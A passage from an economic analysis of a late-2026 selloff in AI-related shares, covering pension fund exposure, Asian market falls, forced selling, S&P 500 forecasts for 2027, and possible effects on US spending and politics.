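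Some funds were much more exposed than others. Colorado's main public fund had 18.7% of its assets in AI-related companies. CalPERS, California's fund and the largest in the country, had 10.4%, or $65.2 billion.

Few of these funds had set out to bet on AI. Most hold broad index funds, and their exposure grew as AI shares rose. 华尔街见闻 reports that Markov Processes International, which analyses investment returns, studied about 50 large pension funds and found that their average AI exposure was barely higher than the market's. CalPERS was an exception, mainly because of its investments in large private companies.

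Anthony Randazzo, who runs Equable, argues in *The Same Bet, A Thousand Times* that the largest state pension systems have ended up clustered in the same investments. He notes that the average funded ratio, a plan's assets divided by the value of the pensions it has promised, rose from 71.1% in 2020 to 81.2% at the end of 2025. If the same shares lifted most funds, a fall in those shares will hurt most of them at once.

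A retired teacher's pension does not shrink when shares fall, because public pension plans promise a set payment. Employers, taxpayers and sometimes workers cover a shortfall through higher contributions. Governments paid about three-quarters of the $315 billion that went into the plans in 2025, so a lasting loss would mostly fall on state and city budgets.

### How three funds can hold the same bet

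Goldman Sachs estimates that companies building AI infrastructure, including chipmakers and large cloud companies, make up about 40% of the S&P 500's value. US shares are about three-quarters of the value of all developed-country shares, so a saver who holds an S&P 500 fund and a fund that tracks developed-country shares has at least 30% of that second fund in the same companies.

The AI-related share of a bond fund is harder to estimate. Apollo found that AI-related borrowers sold nearly half of the investment-grade corporate bonds (those with good credit ratings) issued in 2026 up to September, but bond funds also hold older bonds. If a fifth of a fund's bonds date from 2026 and half of those are AI-related, the share is 10%, plus any AI-related bonds from earlier years.

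| Fund | Amount | Share in AI companies | Money in AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| World shares | $50,000 | 30% | $15,000 |
| US shares | $30,000 | 40% | $12,000 |
| Corporate bonds | $20,000 | 10% | $2,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | 29% | $29,000 |

The US fund makes this portfolio less diversified because it adds more of what the world fund already holds. It raises the AI part of the saver's shares from 30% to 34%. If AI shares fell 30% and nothing else moved, the saver would lose $8,100. The bonds should do better than the shares, since a bondholder gets paid in full unless the borrower defaults.

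The 29% overstates the saver's dependence on AI in one respect, because it counts the whole of Amazon and Microsoft, which have large businesses that predate the boom. It also leaves out other links to AI. Equable's *The Many Ways AI Will Reshape Pensions* points out that pension funds also own companies that AI could harm, in fields such as legal services and media. Those holdings could lose money even if AI stocks do well.

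### The search for hidden exposure

On 16 November Reuters published an investigation into how investors were trying to measure their exposure to AI, which IBTimes summarised the same day. Investment managers were checking corporate bonds and data-centre suppliers as well as technology shares. Exposure was hard to measure because AI affects a company through its customers, suppliers, costs and investment plans, none of which appear on a list of a fund's holdings.

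The headline figure of more than $6 trillion in losses comes from an index of the AI supply chain, which 中财网's *AI抛售超6万亿美元 低AI敞口行业逆势涨5%* (2026) identifies as MSCI's AI Value Chain index. MSCI launched 14 such indexes on 29 September, as 황 (2026) reported in *MSCI, AI 밸류체인 인덱스 14종 출시*, and the losses are counted from the next day.

According to 中财网, AI-related shares fell about 14% while a group of industries with little AI exposure rose about 5%. A 14% fall would produce a $6 trillion loss only if the shares had been worth about $43 trillion. Reuters put the value of large companies with direct AI exposure at only $25.3 trillion, so the figures probably cover different companies or dates.

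Individual funds also had trouble measuring their exposure to AI. Los Angeles County's pension fund reviewed its whole portfolio earlier in the year and concluded that between 8% and 19% of it was related to AI. Monte Tarbox, chief investment officer of New York City's pension system, turned down one private equity fund because it held too much AI.

An index of AI-related shares had beaten the wider market by about 11 percentage points a year over roughly the previous two years, according to 华尔街见闻. A pension fund that avoided AI shares would have been safer in November but would have missed large gains before then.

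### Asia fell first and furthest

By the close on 6 November, Japan's Nikkei 225 was more than 20% below its June peak, and South Korea's Kospi was 40% below its own, according to World Socialist Web Site's *AI plunge delivers global shock* (2026). The S&P 500 was then less than 6% below a record it had set a month earlier.

Seoul and Tokyo finish trading before New York opens, so the order of losses helps to show which market was following which. The Kospi dropped 5.3% on 5 November, hours before the S&P 500 lost 4.4%. The next day, after the American losses, the Kospi fell by as much as 8.8%, which triggered a 20-minute trading halt, and closed down 6.02%. It lost about 11% over the two days. Trading halts give investors time to find cash or cancel orders, but they had become common in Seoul that year, so this one may have done little to calm investors.

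| | Fall on 6 November | Fall since June peak |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Nearly 11% | Almost 60% |
| SK hynix | 10.4% | – |
| Samsung Electronics | 6.4% | – |
| Kospi (South Korea) | 6.0% | 40% |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | About 6% | More than 20% |
| TSMC | 4.7% | – |
| Taiex (Taiwan) | 4.5% | – |
| Singapore's main index | 2.9% | – |
| Stoxx 600 (Europe) | About 1% | – |

Hürriyet Daily News reported the figures for Europe and for the Kospi's close. Tokyo had its worst day since the tariff panic of April 2025.

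On Friday 20 November the Nikkei and the Kospi both fell more than 5%, again before New York opened. Thursday's US losses probably prompted these falls, but the much larger US losses came later on Friday and cannot have caused them.

Asian indexes again had the world's sharpest losses on 4 December, which Newsday attributes to their heavier emphasis on AI. SoftBank went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss after the report on OpenAI's revenue, a drop of about 19% from its early price. OpenAI has no listed shares, so SoftBank is one of the few stocks investors can sell when they lose confidence in OpenAI.

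Asia's role in the AI industry explains much of the difference. Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips, and TSMC makes the processors. When a hyperscaler cuts its spending, it keeps the cash but its suppliers lose the sale, so their shares should fall further than its own.

These suppliers also make up a very large share of their home markets. If Samsung and SK hynix each made up 20% of the Kospi, their falls on 6 November would account for roughly 3.4 points of the index's 6-point loss, or just over half. All other Korean shares would have fallen more than 4% on average, so Korean investors would still have been selling nearly everything else.

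Europe has fewer large chip companies and more banks, drug makers and consumer brands, so it was less exposed. But a fund of shares from many developed countries gave little protection on 20 November. The MSCI World Index, which covers these countries, fell 3.4%, according to Prokerala, against 3.7% for the S&P 500. The US makes up three-quarters of the index, so shares elsewhere must have fallen about 2.5% on average.

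Industries with little connection to AI held up better than most national stock markets. Even Singapore's market, which investors often treat as safe, fell on 6 November. MSCI's *Scenario Analysis* had suggested that long-dated government bonds could offer more protection than spreading money across countries, and US government bonds gained on 20 November.

### Borrowed money

When investors have borrowed to buy shares, selling can spread to shares that have had no bad news. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 of its own money and borrows $200, then buys $300 of shares, three times its own money. If the shares fall 10% to $270, the fund has $70 left after subtracting the debt. To get back to three times its own money, it can hold only $210 of shares, so it must sell $60 worth, or 22% of what it still has.

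When a fund is forced to sell, its sales push prices down further and may force the next fund to sell. Such a fund often sells whatever it can sell quickly, including shares in good companies, so the fall spreads to shares that have nothing to do with the original problem.

The Financial Times reported a "brutal unwind" on 5 November of technology positions that hedge funds had bought with borrowed money, according to the World Socialist Web Site. Some funds were cutting their holdings at the fastest rate since the Covid-19 pandemic, and small investors were selling too. The report gives no dollar amount, so it doesn't show how much of the day's loss came from forced sales.

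Such positions are hard to see in advance. MSCI had described the summer drop in AI shares as the unwinding of a crowded trade, one that many investors had made at the same time. Jackson (2026), in *Why AI and chip stocks are getting beat down*, reported in July that investors were abandoning momentum trades, which are bets that recent winners will keep rising. By 4 November the bank Citi thought that investors had reduced their risk enough for shares to rise again, but the S&P 500 had its worst day of the selloff the next day.

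### Selling when prices swing more

Some funds hold fewer shares when prices swing more. A fund that aims to keep swings in its value to about 10% a year will put two-thirds of its money in shares if shares swing by 15%. If the swings double to 30%, it can keep only one-third in shares, so it has to sell half of them, whatever its managers think of the companies.

Banks and hedge funds apply similar limits to their traders. Prashant Bhayani, chief investment officer for Asia at BNP Wealth Management, told the Financial Times on 6 November that many people were "being blown out of their risk budgets" in technology. A risk budget caps how much a trader stands to lose, and the same holding uses up more of that budget when prices swing more.

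Expected volatility reached its highest level since April 2025 on 20 November, which gave funds that cut their holdings when volatility rises a reason to sell. We can only infer that they sold on a large scale. This would fit the broad selling from 16 to 19 November, when small companies fell about as far as technology shares, but fear of higher interest rates could have produced the same pattern. On the morning of 20 November even Meta and Microsoft were falling, although investors had treated the technology giants as havens during earlier AI scares, according to Morningstar.

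Other large investors may have slowed the fall. A pension fund that aims to keep 60% of its money in shares has to buy more when their prices drop. Index funds sell when their investors withdraw money, not just because prices have fallen.

### Bitcoin, gold and the need for cash

Investors who have to repay loans may sell assets unrelated to AI. On 20 November bitcoin fell 5.1% to $58,333 and ether, another cryptocurrency, fell 8% to $1,601. Prokerala reported that the selling had also reached metals and emerging-market assets. The reason for these falls is not well documented. Many people who own cryptocurrencies also own technology shares, and they may have sold both because they had become more cautious, without needing the cash.

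The evidence of forced selling is weaker still for gold. Gold traded at about $4,066 an ounce late on 6 November, the day after the first big fall in US shares. An undated headline beside Prokerala's report of 21 November attributes a plunge of up to 6.6% in gold and silver to a stronger dollar, rising bond yields and expectations of higher Federal Reserve rates. Treasury yields fell every day from 16 to 20 November, so the plunge may have happened the week before. Higher yields make gold less attractive because it pays no interest, which is enough to explain the plunge without forced sales.

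The bond market is a better test of how widespread the need for cash was. In March 2020 investors needed cash so badly that for several days they sold even US government bonds, and yields jumped. On 20 November 2026 they bought those bonds instead. Some funds were clearly short of cash, but investors as a whole were looking for safety.

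## Forecasts of how far shares could fall

All the main bank and brokerage forecasts in two December tallies put the S&P 500 higher at the end of 2027 than on 4 December 2026. Predictions of a further fall came mostly from research firms and commentators, or from banks describing what could go wrong.

### The range of forecasts

Reuters' *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (2026) listed 11 forecasts on 1 December. They averaged about 8,591, 17% above the previous close, and the highest were 9,000, from Deutsche Bank and Jefferies. Ro (2026), in *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market*, adds three more cautious banks, Bank of America, RBC and Citigroup, which lower the average to about 8,475. The most hopeful forecast was 10,000, from Steve Chiavarone of the fund manager Federated Hermes. He thought that slightly slower building of data centres would ease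 inflation and let cash flows catch up, according to Ma (2026), in *Stock market correction?*

Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics made the most fully argued forecast of a fall. She calculated that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending. She expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10% in 2028. She forecasts that investors will react early, leaving the S&P 500 at about 6,500 at the end of 2027, 17% below its October record (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). She expects considerably larger falls in indexes with a larger share of technology stocks.

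The table gives forecasts for the end of 2027, with the percentage change from the 4 December close of 7,297.07.

| Forecaster | Business | Date | S&P 500 | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Hermes | Fund manager | 21 November | 10,000 | +37% | Slower building makes the boom last |
| Fundstrat (Lee) | Research | 30 November | 8,900 | +22% | Investors pay a higher multiple |
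| Morgan Stanley | Bank | 16 November | 8,700 | +19% | Profit growth, cheaper oil |
| Yardeni | Research | 21 November | 8,500–9,000 | +16% to +23% | No recession in sight |
| Société Générale | Bank | 20 November | 8,500 | +16% | Fed stops raising rates in March |
| JPMorgan | Bank | 24 November | 8,200 | +12% | Profit growth above 15% |
| Bank of America | Bank | 24 November | 7,800 | +7% | More new shares, fewer buybacks |
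| Capital Economics | Research | 6 November | About 6,500 | −11% | AI investment slows, then falls |

Michael Hartnett, Bank of America's chief investment strategist, published three scenarios for the S&P 500 in 2027: 6,666 in a hard landing (a sharp economic downturn), 7,777 in a soft landing and 8,888 in a broad bubble, according to EconoTimes' *Hartnett Maps 2027 S&P 500 Scenarios From 6,666 to 8,888* (2026). He plainly chose the numbers for their pattern, so they are only rough guides. His main worry was that few investors had prepared for a hard landing. Only 3% of fund managers in the bank's November survey expected one, according to 吳's *美國銀行示警2027硬著陸風險 標普500恐下探6666點* (2026).

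Clem Chambers, founder of the financial news site ANewFN, gave a gloomier forecast on 5 November. He said US shares could fall 25% unless Democrats made clear that they did not oppose AI, and 30% to 40% if politicians restricted it, according to EconoTimes' *Chambers Says AI Curbs Could Put U.S. Stocks at Risk* (2026). A 25% fall from that day's close would take the S&P 500 to about 5,500.

Banks earn fees when clients trade and when companies sell new shares, so banks, like fund managers, do better when people buy shares. Research firms and news sites need attention, and a striking forecast in either direction can attract it. These incentives don't make a forecast wrong, but they do mean that a list of brokers' targets is not a neutral sample of opinion.

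### Expected profit times a multiple

Banks usually estimate the profit per share of the S&P 500 and multiply it by the forward P/E they think investors will pay:

index level = expected profit per share × forward P/E

The banks' S&P targets depend heavily on which year's profit they use. Morgan Stanley reached 8,700 by multiplying its 2028 profit forecast of $458 by 19, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley's Wilson Sets 8,700 S&P Target After One Last Dip* (2026). JPMorgan also used a multiple of 19, but its target of 8,200 fits its 2027 profit forecast of $430 (19 × $430 = $8,170). Nearly all of the 500-point gap therefore comes from the choice of year. Using 2028 profits makes sense for a forecast of prices at the end of 2027, but 2028 is also the year in which Redwood expects AI investment to fall.

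The example below uses the earnings of $427.70 that analysts expect for 2027, so it shows what the index would be worth around the end of 2026. The multiple at the October high was about 18.8, close to the ten-year average of 19.1. These two multiples give a narrow range, from 8,041 to 8,169, so the table also includes the 15-year average and the multiple of 16.4 that Yardeni gives for 20 November, the lowest since the bear market of 2022.

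| Multiple | Profit of $427.70 | Profit 15% lower, $363.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 19.1 (ten-year average) | 8,169 | 6,944 |
| 18.8 (October high, estimated) | 8,041 | 6,835 |
| 17.6 (15-year average) | 7,528 | 6,398 |
| 16.4 (20 November) | 7,014 | 5,962 |

Cutting the profit forecast by 15%, to $363.55, lowers every level by 15%. The lower forecast is only 1% below the profit expected for 2026, so the cut means that profits stop growing, which is not an extreme assumption.

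Investors also tend to pay a lower multiple when profits disappoint. If the multiple fell from 19.1 to 16.4 alongside the 15% cut, the index would drop 27%, from 8,169 to 5,962. That level is 24% below the October record, well into a bear market.

The same formula shows what each forecast assumes. Redwood's forecast of 6,500 does not require a collapse in profits, since it is about 18 times earnings of $363.55 a share. Société Générale expects lower profits in 2027 than Bank of America ($400 a share against $420), but its target is 700 points higher because it expects multiples to rise once the Fed finishes raising rates.

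Estimates of the current multiple can also differ widely. On 19 November, Ajay Rajadhyaksha of Barclays, which also forecast 8,700, argued that leading chip companies, at three to four times expected profits, were too cheap for a bubble about to burst, according to MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds* (2026). Yardeni's figures for the next day, after chip shares had fallen another 10.7%, were 9.4 for the S&P 500's chip industry and 8.1 for Nvidia, so Rajadhyaksha's figure can describe only a few companies, perhaps makers of memory chips. Yardeni also warned that tighter US export controls could reduce demand for chips, which would lower profits after multiples had already fallen.

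### Comparison with past falls

Some forecasters assume that shares will behave as they did in similar past episodes. In 2022, for example, the S&P 500 fell about 25%, and the same fall from the October 2026 record would take it to about 5,860. In September, some analysts predicted a 21% fall in 2027 because most of the factors they watch were at or near the levels that had preceded past market peaks (Ma, 2026, *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%*).

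Forecasts of how far shares could fall depend on which past episodes the forecaster chooses. Yardeni expects no bear market because he sees no recession coming, but the United States had a bear market in 2022 without a recession.

The index of chip shares had already passed the 40% threshold for a crash, measured on daily prices though not on monthly ones. It was 34% below its June peak before it lost 10.7% on 20 November, according to MarketWatch's article on Barclays, which makes a total fall of about 41%.

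In October Dario Perkins of TS Lombard modelled a scenario in which AI capital spending collapsed. He estimated that the S&P 500 would fall 30%, wiping out about $20 trillion of market value. His estimate does not indicate how likely such a collapse is.

### Levels on a price chart

Chart analysts use only past prices. They look for support, a level at which enough buyers have appeared before to stop a fall. They also watch the 200-day moving average, the mean of the last 200 closing levels. These levels may matter partly because many investors place orders near them, but neither contains information about profits.

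On 18 November, Mike Wilson of Morgan Stanley put the S&P 500's support zone at 7,100 to 7,300. He thought the index would probably return to that range before the end of the year, and advised investors to buy when it did. The index closed within the range the next day, at 7,175.83, but on 20 November it closed 2.7% below the bottom of the range. An investor who bought at the close on 19 November was up 1.7% by 4 December.

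Joachim Klement, whose newsletter had described the research on bubble talk, is also a strategist at the British investment bank Panmure Liberum. In early October he forecast that the S&P 500 would fall to 5,000 by the end of 2027, because hyperscalers had almost run out of free cash flow and borrowing was becoming too expensive. 卞 (2026) reports in *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？* that he advised clients to move into food, tobacco and drug companies when the index dropped below its 200-day average, rather than sell at once.

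Yardeni reported that the S&P 500 fell below that average in the week of 16 to 20 November, while its equal-weight version held at its own average. An investor who followed Klement's rule at Friday's close would have sold at the lowest close of the episode, just before a 5.6% recovery. The rule is meant to avoid a fall of about a third, but it will sometimes give a false alarm.

### What option prices show

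A call option gives its owner the right to buy at a fixed price, and is worth more when the market rises. A put option gives the right to sell at a fixed price, and is worth more when the market falls. Both kinds cost more when traders expect larger moves. The Cboe Volatility Index states the expected 30-day move as a yearly percentage, and dividing by the square root of 12 converts it to a month. For a reading of 30, chosen only as an example:

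30% ÷ √12 = 8.7%

At that reading, option prices imply roughly a two-in-three chance that the S&P 500 will be within 8.7% of its current level a month from now.

The volatility index does not predict whether shares will rise or fall, because it is calculated from the prices of both calls and puts. It often jumps when shares fall, since frightened investors pay more for puts. But owning the S&P 500 and a put on it has the same payoff as holding a call and some cash, so traders can profit from any large gap between the prices of the two combinations. Their trades make calls expensive when puts are expensive. Share prices jumped on 23 November, one trading day after the volatility index touched its 52-week high.

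Option prices usually overstate the moves that follow, because sellers of this protection want to be paid for the risk of a crash. They still show how uncertain a year-long forecast must be. If yearly volatility were 20%, close to its long-run average, the index would have a two-in-three chance of being between about 5,840 and 8,760 a year after the 4 December close, a range that includes both Redwood's 6,500 and Morgan Stanley's 8,700.

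### What happened by 4 December

Most of these forecasts are for the end of 2027, so a rise to 7,404 on 1 December and a fall to 7,297 three days later cannot confirm or refute them. The forecast percentage gains need care because they change with prices even when the target stays the same. Morgan Stanley's target of 8,700 implied a gain of 15% when Wilson published it, 26% at the close on 20 November and 19% on 4 December.

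Within two weeks of Redwood's forecast of 6,500 for the S&P 500, the index had fallen about halfway to that level, but on 4 December it was only about 1% lower than when she published. Yardeni's forecast of 7,500 is for an earlier date, the end of 2026. The index was 1.3% below that level on 1 December, and on 4 December it needed to rise 2.8% to reach it.

### The forecasters' records

In late 2025 Deutsche Bank forecast that the S&P 500 would end 2026 at 8,000, Morgan Stanley forecast 7,800 and Bank of America 7,100. How good these forecasts look depends on the day:

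| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Compared with 6 October | With 20 November | With 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank, 8,000 | 2% too high | 16% too high | 10% too high |
| Morgan Stanley, 7,800 | Almost exact | 13% too high | 7% too high |
| Bank of America, 7,100 | 9% too low | 3% too high | 3% too low |

When the market hit its record in October, Morgan Stanley's forecast looked the most accurate and Bank of America's the least. Six weeks later Bank of America's looked the most accurate. Which forecast ends up closest will depend on the last weeks of December.

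Even a perfect profit forecast would not have helped much in predicting share prices. In October 2025 analysts expected S&P 500 companies to earn $304.88 per share in 2026, according to Butters, and by 3 December 2026 they expected $367.07, about 20% more. But the index had gained only 6.6% for the year by 4 December, because its forward P/E had fallen from 22.2 in mid-January to about 17. Someone who knew in January what profits analysts would expect by December, and assumed the forward P/E would stay the same, would have forecast an index level of about 9,500.

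Forecasters also change their minds quickly. In mid-September Klement expected the S&P 500 to end 2027 at 8,300. Over about three weeks he lowered that forecast by 3,300 points, while the index was rising. Yardeni made his latest cut the day after the November low, when much of the fall he was allowing for had already happened.

Ro (2026) says in *One key stat to remember* that one-year targets nearly always miss by more than a few percentage points. Any single target therefore deserves little weight, even from a forecaster who was right last time. A forecaster's one-year targets give only one result a year, and shares often rise or fall by 15% or more in that time, so it could take decades to distinguish skill from luck.

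## Risks to the economy and to AI policy

A fall in share prices can help cause a recession, mainly because people who feel poorer spend less and companies invest less. Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026) described both effects on 17 November. The November losses were probably too small to stop the US economy growing, but a fall two or three times as deep might be enough.

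### How much less households would spend

Economists measure this "wealth effect" in cents of yearly spending per dollar of wealth gained or lost. In a 2025 Federal Reserve note, Beach, Gamber and Moran estimated it at about 3.4 cents in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). They link the decline to the growing concentration of wealth. Bigot and Espic found 2.7 cents in a study for the French central bank.

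S&P 500 companies had lost about $8 trillion of market value by 20 November. Foreign investors bore roughly $2.8 trillion of that, and Americans bore the other $5 trillion or so, including losses through pensions and funds. By 4 December the recovery had reduced Americans' losses to about $3 trillion. US output is roughly $33 trillion a year, estimated from consumer spending of $22.5 trillion, which is usually just over two-thirds of output.

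| Americans' loss on shares | At 2 cents | At 3 cents | At 4 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion (4 December) | $60 billion, 0.2% of output | $90 billion, 0.3% | $120 billion, 0.4% |
| $5 trillion (20 November) | $100 billion, 0.3% | $150 billion, 0.5% | $200 billion, 0.6% |
| $17 trillion (a 30% fall) | $340 billion, 1.0% | $510 billion, 1.5% | $680 billion, 2.1% |

The last row adapts an estimate by the economist Dean Baker, who has long warned of an AI bubble. He calculated that a 30% fall would destroy $24 trillion of wealth and cut spending by $720 billion, just over 2% of GDP (*Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, Baker 2026). But foreigners own about 30% of US shares, and their losses should have little effect on spending in the US.

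Estimates of the ratio vary more widely than the table shows. Ma (2025) reported a ratio of 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. Jason Furman, another economist, thinks it has been only about 1 cent since the pandemic. He argues that if people had been spending their share gains, consumption would now be an unusually large part of GDP, and it is not. Baker replies that households may see buying a home as spending, while the GDP accounts treat it as investment. Baker may be right, but with Furman's figure, the damage in the table's middle column would be two-thirds smaller.

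Other evidence suggests that spending does depend on shares. Total wages paid in the US economy rose only 0.6% in a year after inflation, while consumption grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter (Baker, 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). Bigot and Espic attribute about half of 2025's consumption growth to gains on shares. Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics, warned in June that the economy relied on spending by the richest 20%, who in turn relied on high share prices (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*).

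Shares also make up 31% of household wealth, compared with 26% in 2000, so the same percentage fall now does more harm. This may be why Mitra and Rapach, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, found that share prices now have a stronger effect on total consumption, although spending probably changes by fewer cents for each dollar gained or lost in shares than it did in 2000. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (September 2026), they modelled falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 and projected drops in consumption that were "sizable by historical standards". Their paper is the nearest thing to an official warning, though it gives their own views and not the Fed's. The S&P 500's fall of 11.6% was less than half of their mildest case.

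### What a cut in AI investment would subtract

Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment grew 37.4%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Business investment is about a seventh of US output, so it added roughly 1.8 percentage points to economic growth, about half of the 3.4% first reported. Baker attributes nearly all of the investment growth to AI. The government later raised its estimate of economic growth to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending were higher than first estimated, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

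The estimate of "about half" overstates how much the economy depends on AI, because many of the chips come from abroad. When an American company buys a $100 chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100. GDP measures only what the country produces, so it does not change. The economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which mostly employs people in the United States.

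The largest AI spenders plan to invest up to $828 billion in 2026. Cutting that by a quarter would remove $207 billion, equal to 0.6% of US output. If equipment made up 65% of the cut, the same share as at Alphabet, and was all imported, US output would fall by only about $72 billion, or 0.2%. The true figure is uncertain because the United States makes some of the equipment and some of the data centres are in other countries.

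Economic growth could also slow without any cut in spending, because growth depends on how much spending rises from one year to the next. Chinn notes that hyperscalers plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026, equal to 1.5% of output before subtracting imports. If their spending stayed level instead, that contribution to growth would disappear.

If shares had stayed at their November low, households would have cut spending by about 0.5% of output, assuming they spend 3 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose. A one-quarter cut in AI investment would bring the total reduction to roughly 0.7% to 1.1% of output. Economists on average expect growth of 2.2% in 2027, so the economy would still grow. If shares fell 30% instead, the total would be roughly 1.7% to 2.1%, and growth would almost stop. Neither estimate includes the resulting job losses, which would reduce spending further.

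### The odds economists gave

Most economists did not expect a recession soon. On 18 November, Pringle (2026) reported in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* that the New York Fed's model put the chance of a recession before October 2027 at 12.4%. The model uses the gap between long-term and short-term Treasury yields, and a narrow or negative gap indicates a higher chance of recession. Worries about government debt had helped push up long-term yields in 2026, so the model may have understated the risk.

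Betting odds on a 2026 recession were near zero on 8 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026). The year had less than eight weeks left, so these odds are of almost no use for judging the effect of the selloff.

A survey of macroeconomists by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School, with results dated 30 November, is more useful because it followed the worst of the fall. The most common forecast was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). The economists thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. They shared investors' worry about AI but expected any trouble to come later.

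Capital Economics, which forecast 6,500 for the S&P 500, also thinks a recession is unlikely as long as demand for AI services stays firm. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the firm pointed to limited hiring in technology and to long project timelines, which keep construction going after investors lose interest. The firm sees more danger for economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea. A fall in U.S. equipment imports would soften the effect on U.S. growth but reduce those countries' exports.

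### The November data

The US lost a net 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. Other figures published around the same time looked healthy, including those Xinhua reported for job openings and manufacturing.

| Measure | Latest figure | Could it reflect the selloff? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, July to September | 4.3% annual rate | No, it came first |
| Job openings, October | 7.7 million, the most since May 2024 | Hardly, as most of the fall came later |
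| Jobs, November | 6,000 lost | Only the first big fall |
| Unemployment, November | 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025 | Only the first big fall |
| Manufacturing index, November | 55.4 (above 50 means growth) | Partly |
| Consumer sentiment, early December | Still improving | Yes |

The jobs survey asks employers about the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. In November, that was a week after the first big fall in shares and before the worst week. Few employers would have reacted so quickly. The slowdown had also started by September, before the market's record high. The government cut its estimate of that month's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, according to *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

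The job losses were also outside the industries that build AI. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported gains of 13,000 jobs in manufacturing, helped by AI investment, and 8,000 in construction. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and government lost 12,000. I would look first for a wealth effect in restaurants and hotels, but the November survey was too early to show much of one.

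Economists disagreed about the jobs report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "shockingly weak". Weinberg's view has some support, because with fewer immigrants arriving, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. But unemployment fell in November partly because the workforce shrank by about 178,000, so the lower rate is not clear evidence of strength. Long was more worried that hourly pay had risen 3% in a year while prices had risen 3.7%.

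Consumer sentiment is the best evidence so far that the selloff did little immediate harm. Sentiment was recovering from a plunge caused by high fuel prices, Newsday reported, and another measure of confidence rose in late November, according to Choe. But cheaper fuel may have mattered more to most people than shares did. Sentiment surveys are also a poor guide to spending by the richest households, who own most of the shares.

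### Whether the damage stays small

Ed Yardeni wrote in *Tug-of-War* (Yardeni, 2026) on 1 December that investors had been pricing in an AI investment bust and a slowdown, and that the economy did not justify so much panic. By then the S&P 500 had recovered more than half of its loss, and most companies outside AI had kept most of their value. The Russell 2000 index of smaller companies lost only 2.2% in November. The wealth effect depends on lasting losses, so a quick recovery matters more than how far shares fell on the worst day.

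A decline in data centre construction could help some other industries. Baker writes that data centres have taken construction workers from other projects and helped to raise the price of computers, and home building has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. If data centres needed fewer workers and less borrowed money, builders of homes and offices could get both more cheaply. But this would take time, and people who fear losing their jobs are unlikely to buy homes.

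*The next recession*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for workers' interests, describes the US economy as running on a single engine, AI-related spending, and warns that a recession could arrive quickly if that spending falters. The calculations above suggest that this overstates the economy's dependence on AI, because imports offset much of the investment. But disappointment with AI could reduce investment and share prices together. Companies with lower sales might then cut jobs, and the people laid off would spend less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026) suggests watching weekly claims for unemployment benefits for the first signs of this. On 6 November, the number of people receiving benefits was 9.6% lower than at the start of the year.

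Michael Pearce, chief US economist at Oxford Economics, expects strong growth in 2027 but a "deeper and more painful" recession when one comes. The government has large deficits and interest bills, which leave it less money for a rescue than in 2001. He also expects companies to wait for a downturn before replacing staff with AI. After the dot-com crash, output fell only slightly, but employers kept cutting jobs until the summer of 2003. A recession with only a small fall in GDP could therefore still be bad for workers.

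In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn concluded that the wealth lost by early November would not make growth negative. But he left the outcome open because a disorderly fall would raise uncertainty, which also discourages spending.

### The political response

President Trump blamed the Democrats for the selloff. On 22 November he wrote that shares had lost more than $6 trillion since the election and that the Nasdaq had fallen 20%, according to 金融界. The $6 trillion figure is plausible, but 20% is too high if he meant the Nasdaq Composite, which had lost about 12% since 4 November. He also said the crash "will only get worse" if the Democrats "don't change fast", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Trump calls the selloff a crash* (2026). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that several factors had caused the fall, which fits the evidence better.

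Trump had tried to ease public fears about AI before the vote. On 29 September the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with him at the White House. Voters in ten states still backed nearly all the local measures to restrict data centres. Some of the companies that signed the accord lost billions of dollars of market value on 5 November, according to *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost* (Rahman, 2026).

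The selloff does not appear to have changed the Democrats' plans. Steny Hoyer, a senior House Democrat, responded to the jobs report by talking about an "affordability crisis". Voters' complaints about data centres are also partly about the cost of living, because voters blame the centres for higher electricity bills. Falling share prices do not lower those bills, so they give Democrats little reason to drop the limits. A recession might give them a reason if builders began to lose their jobs.

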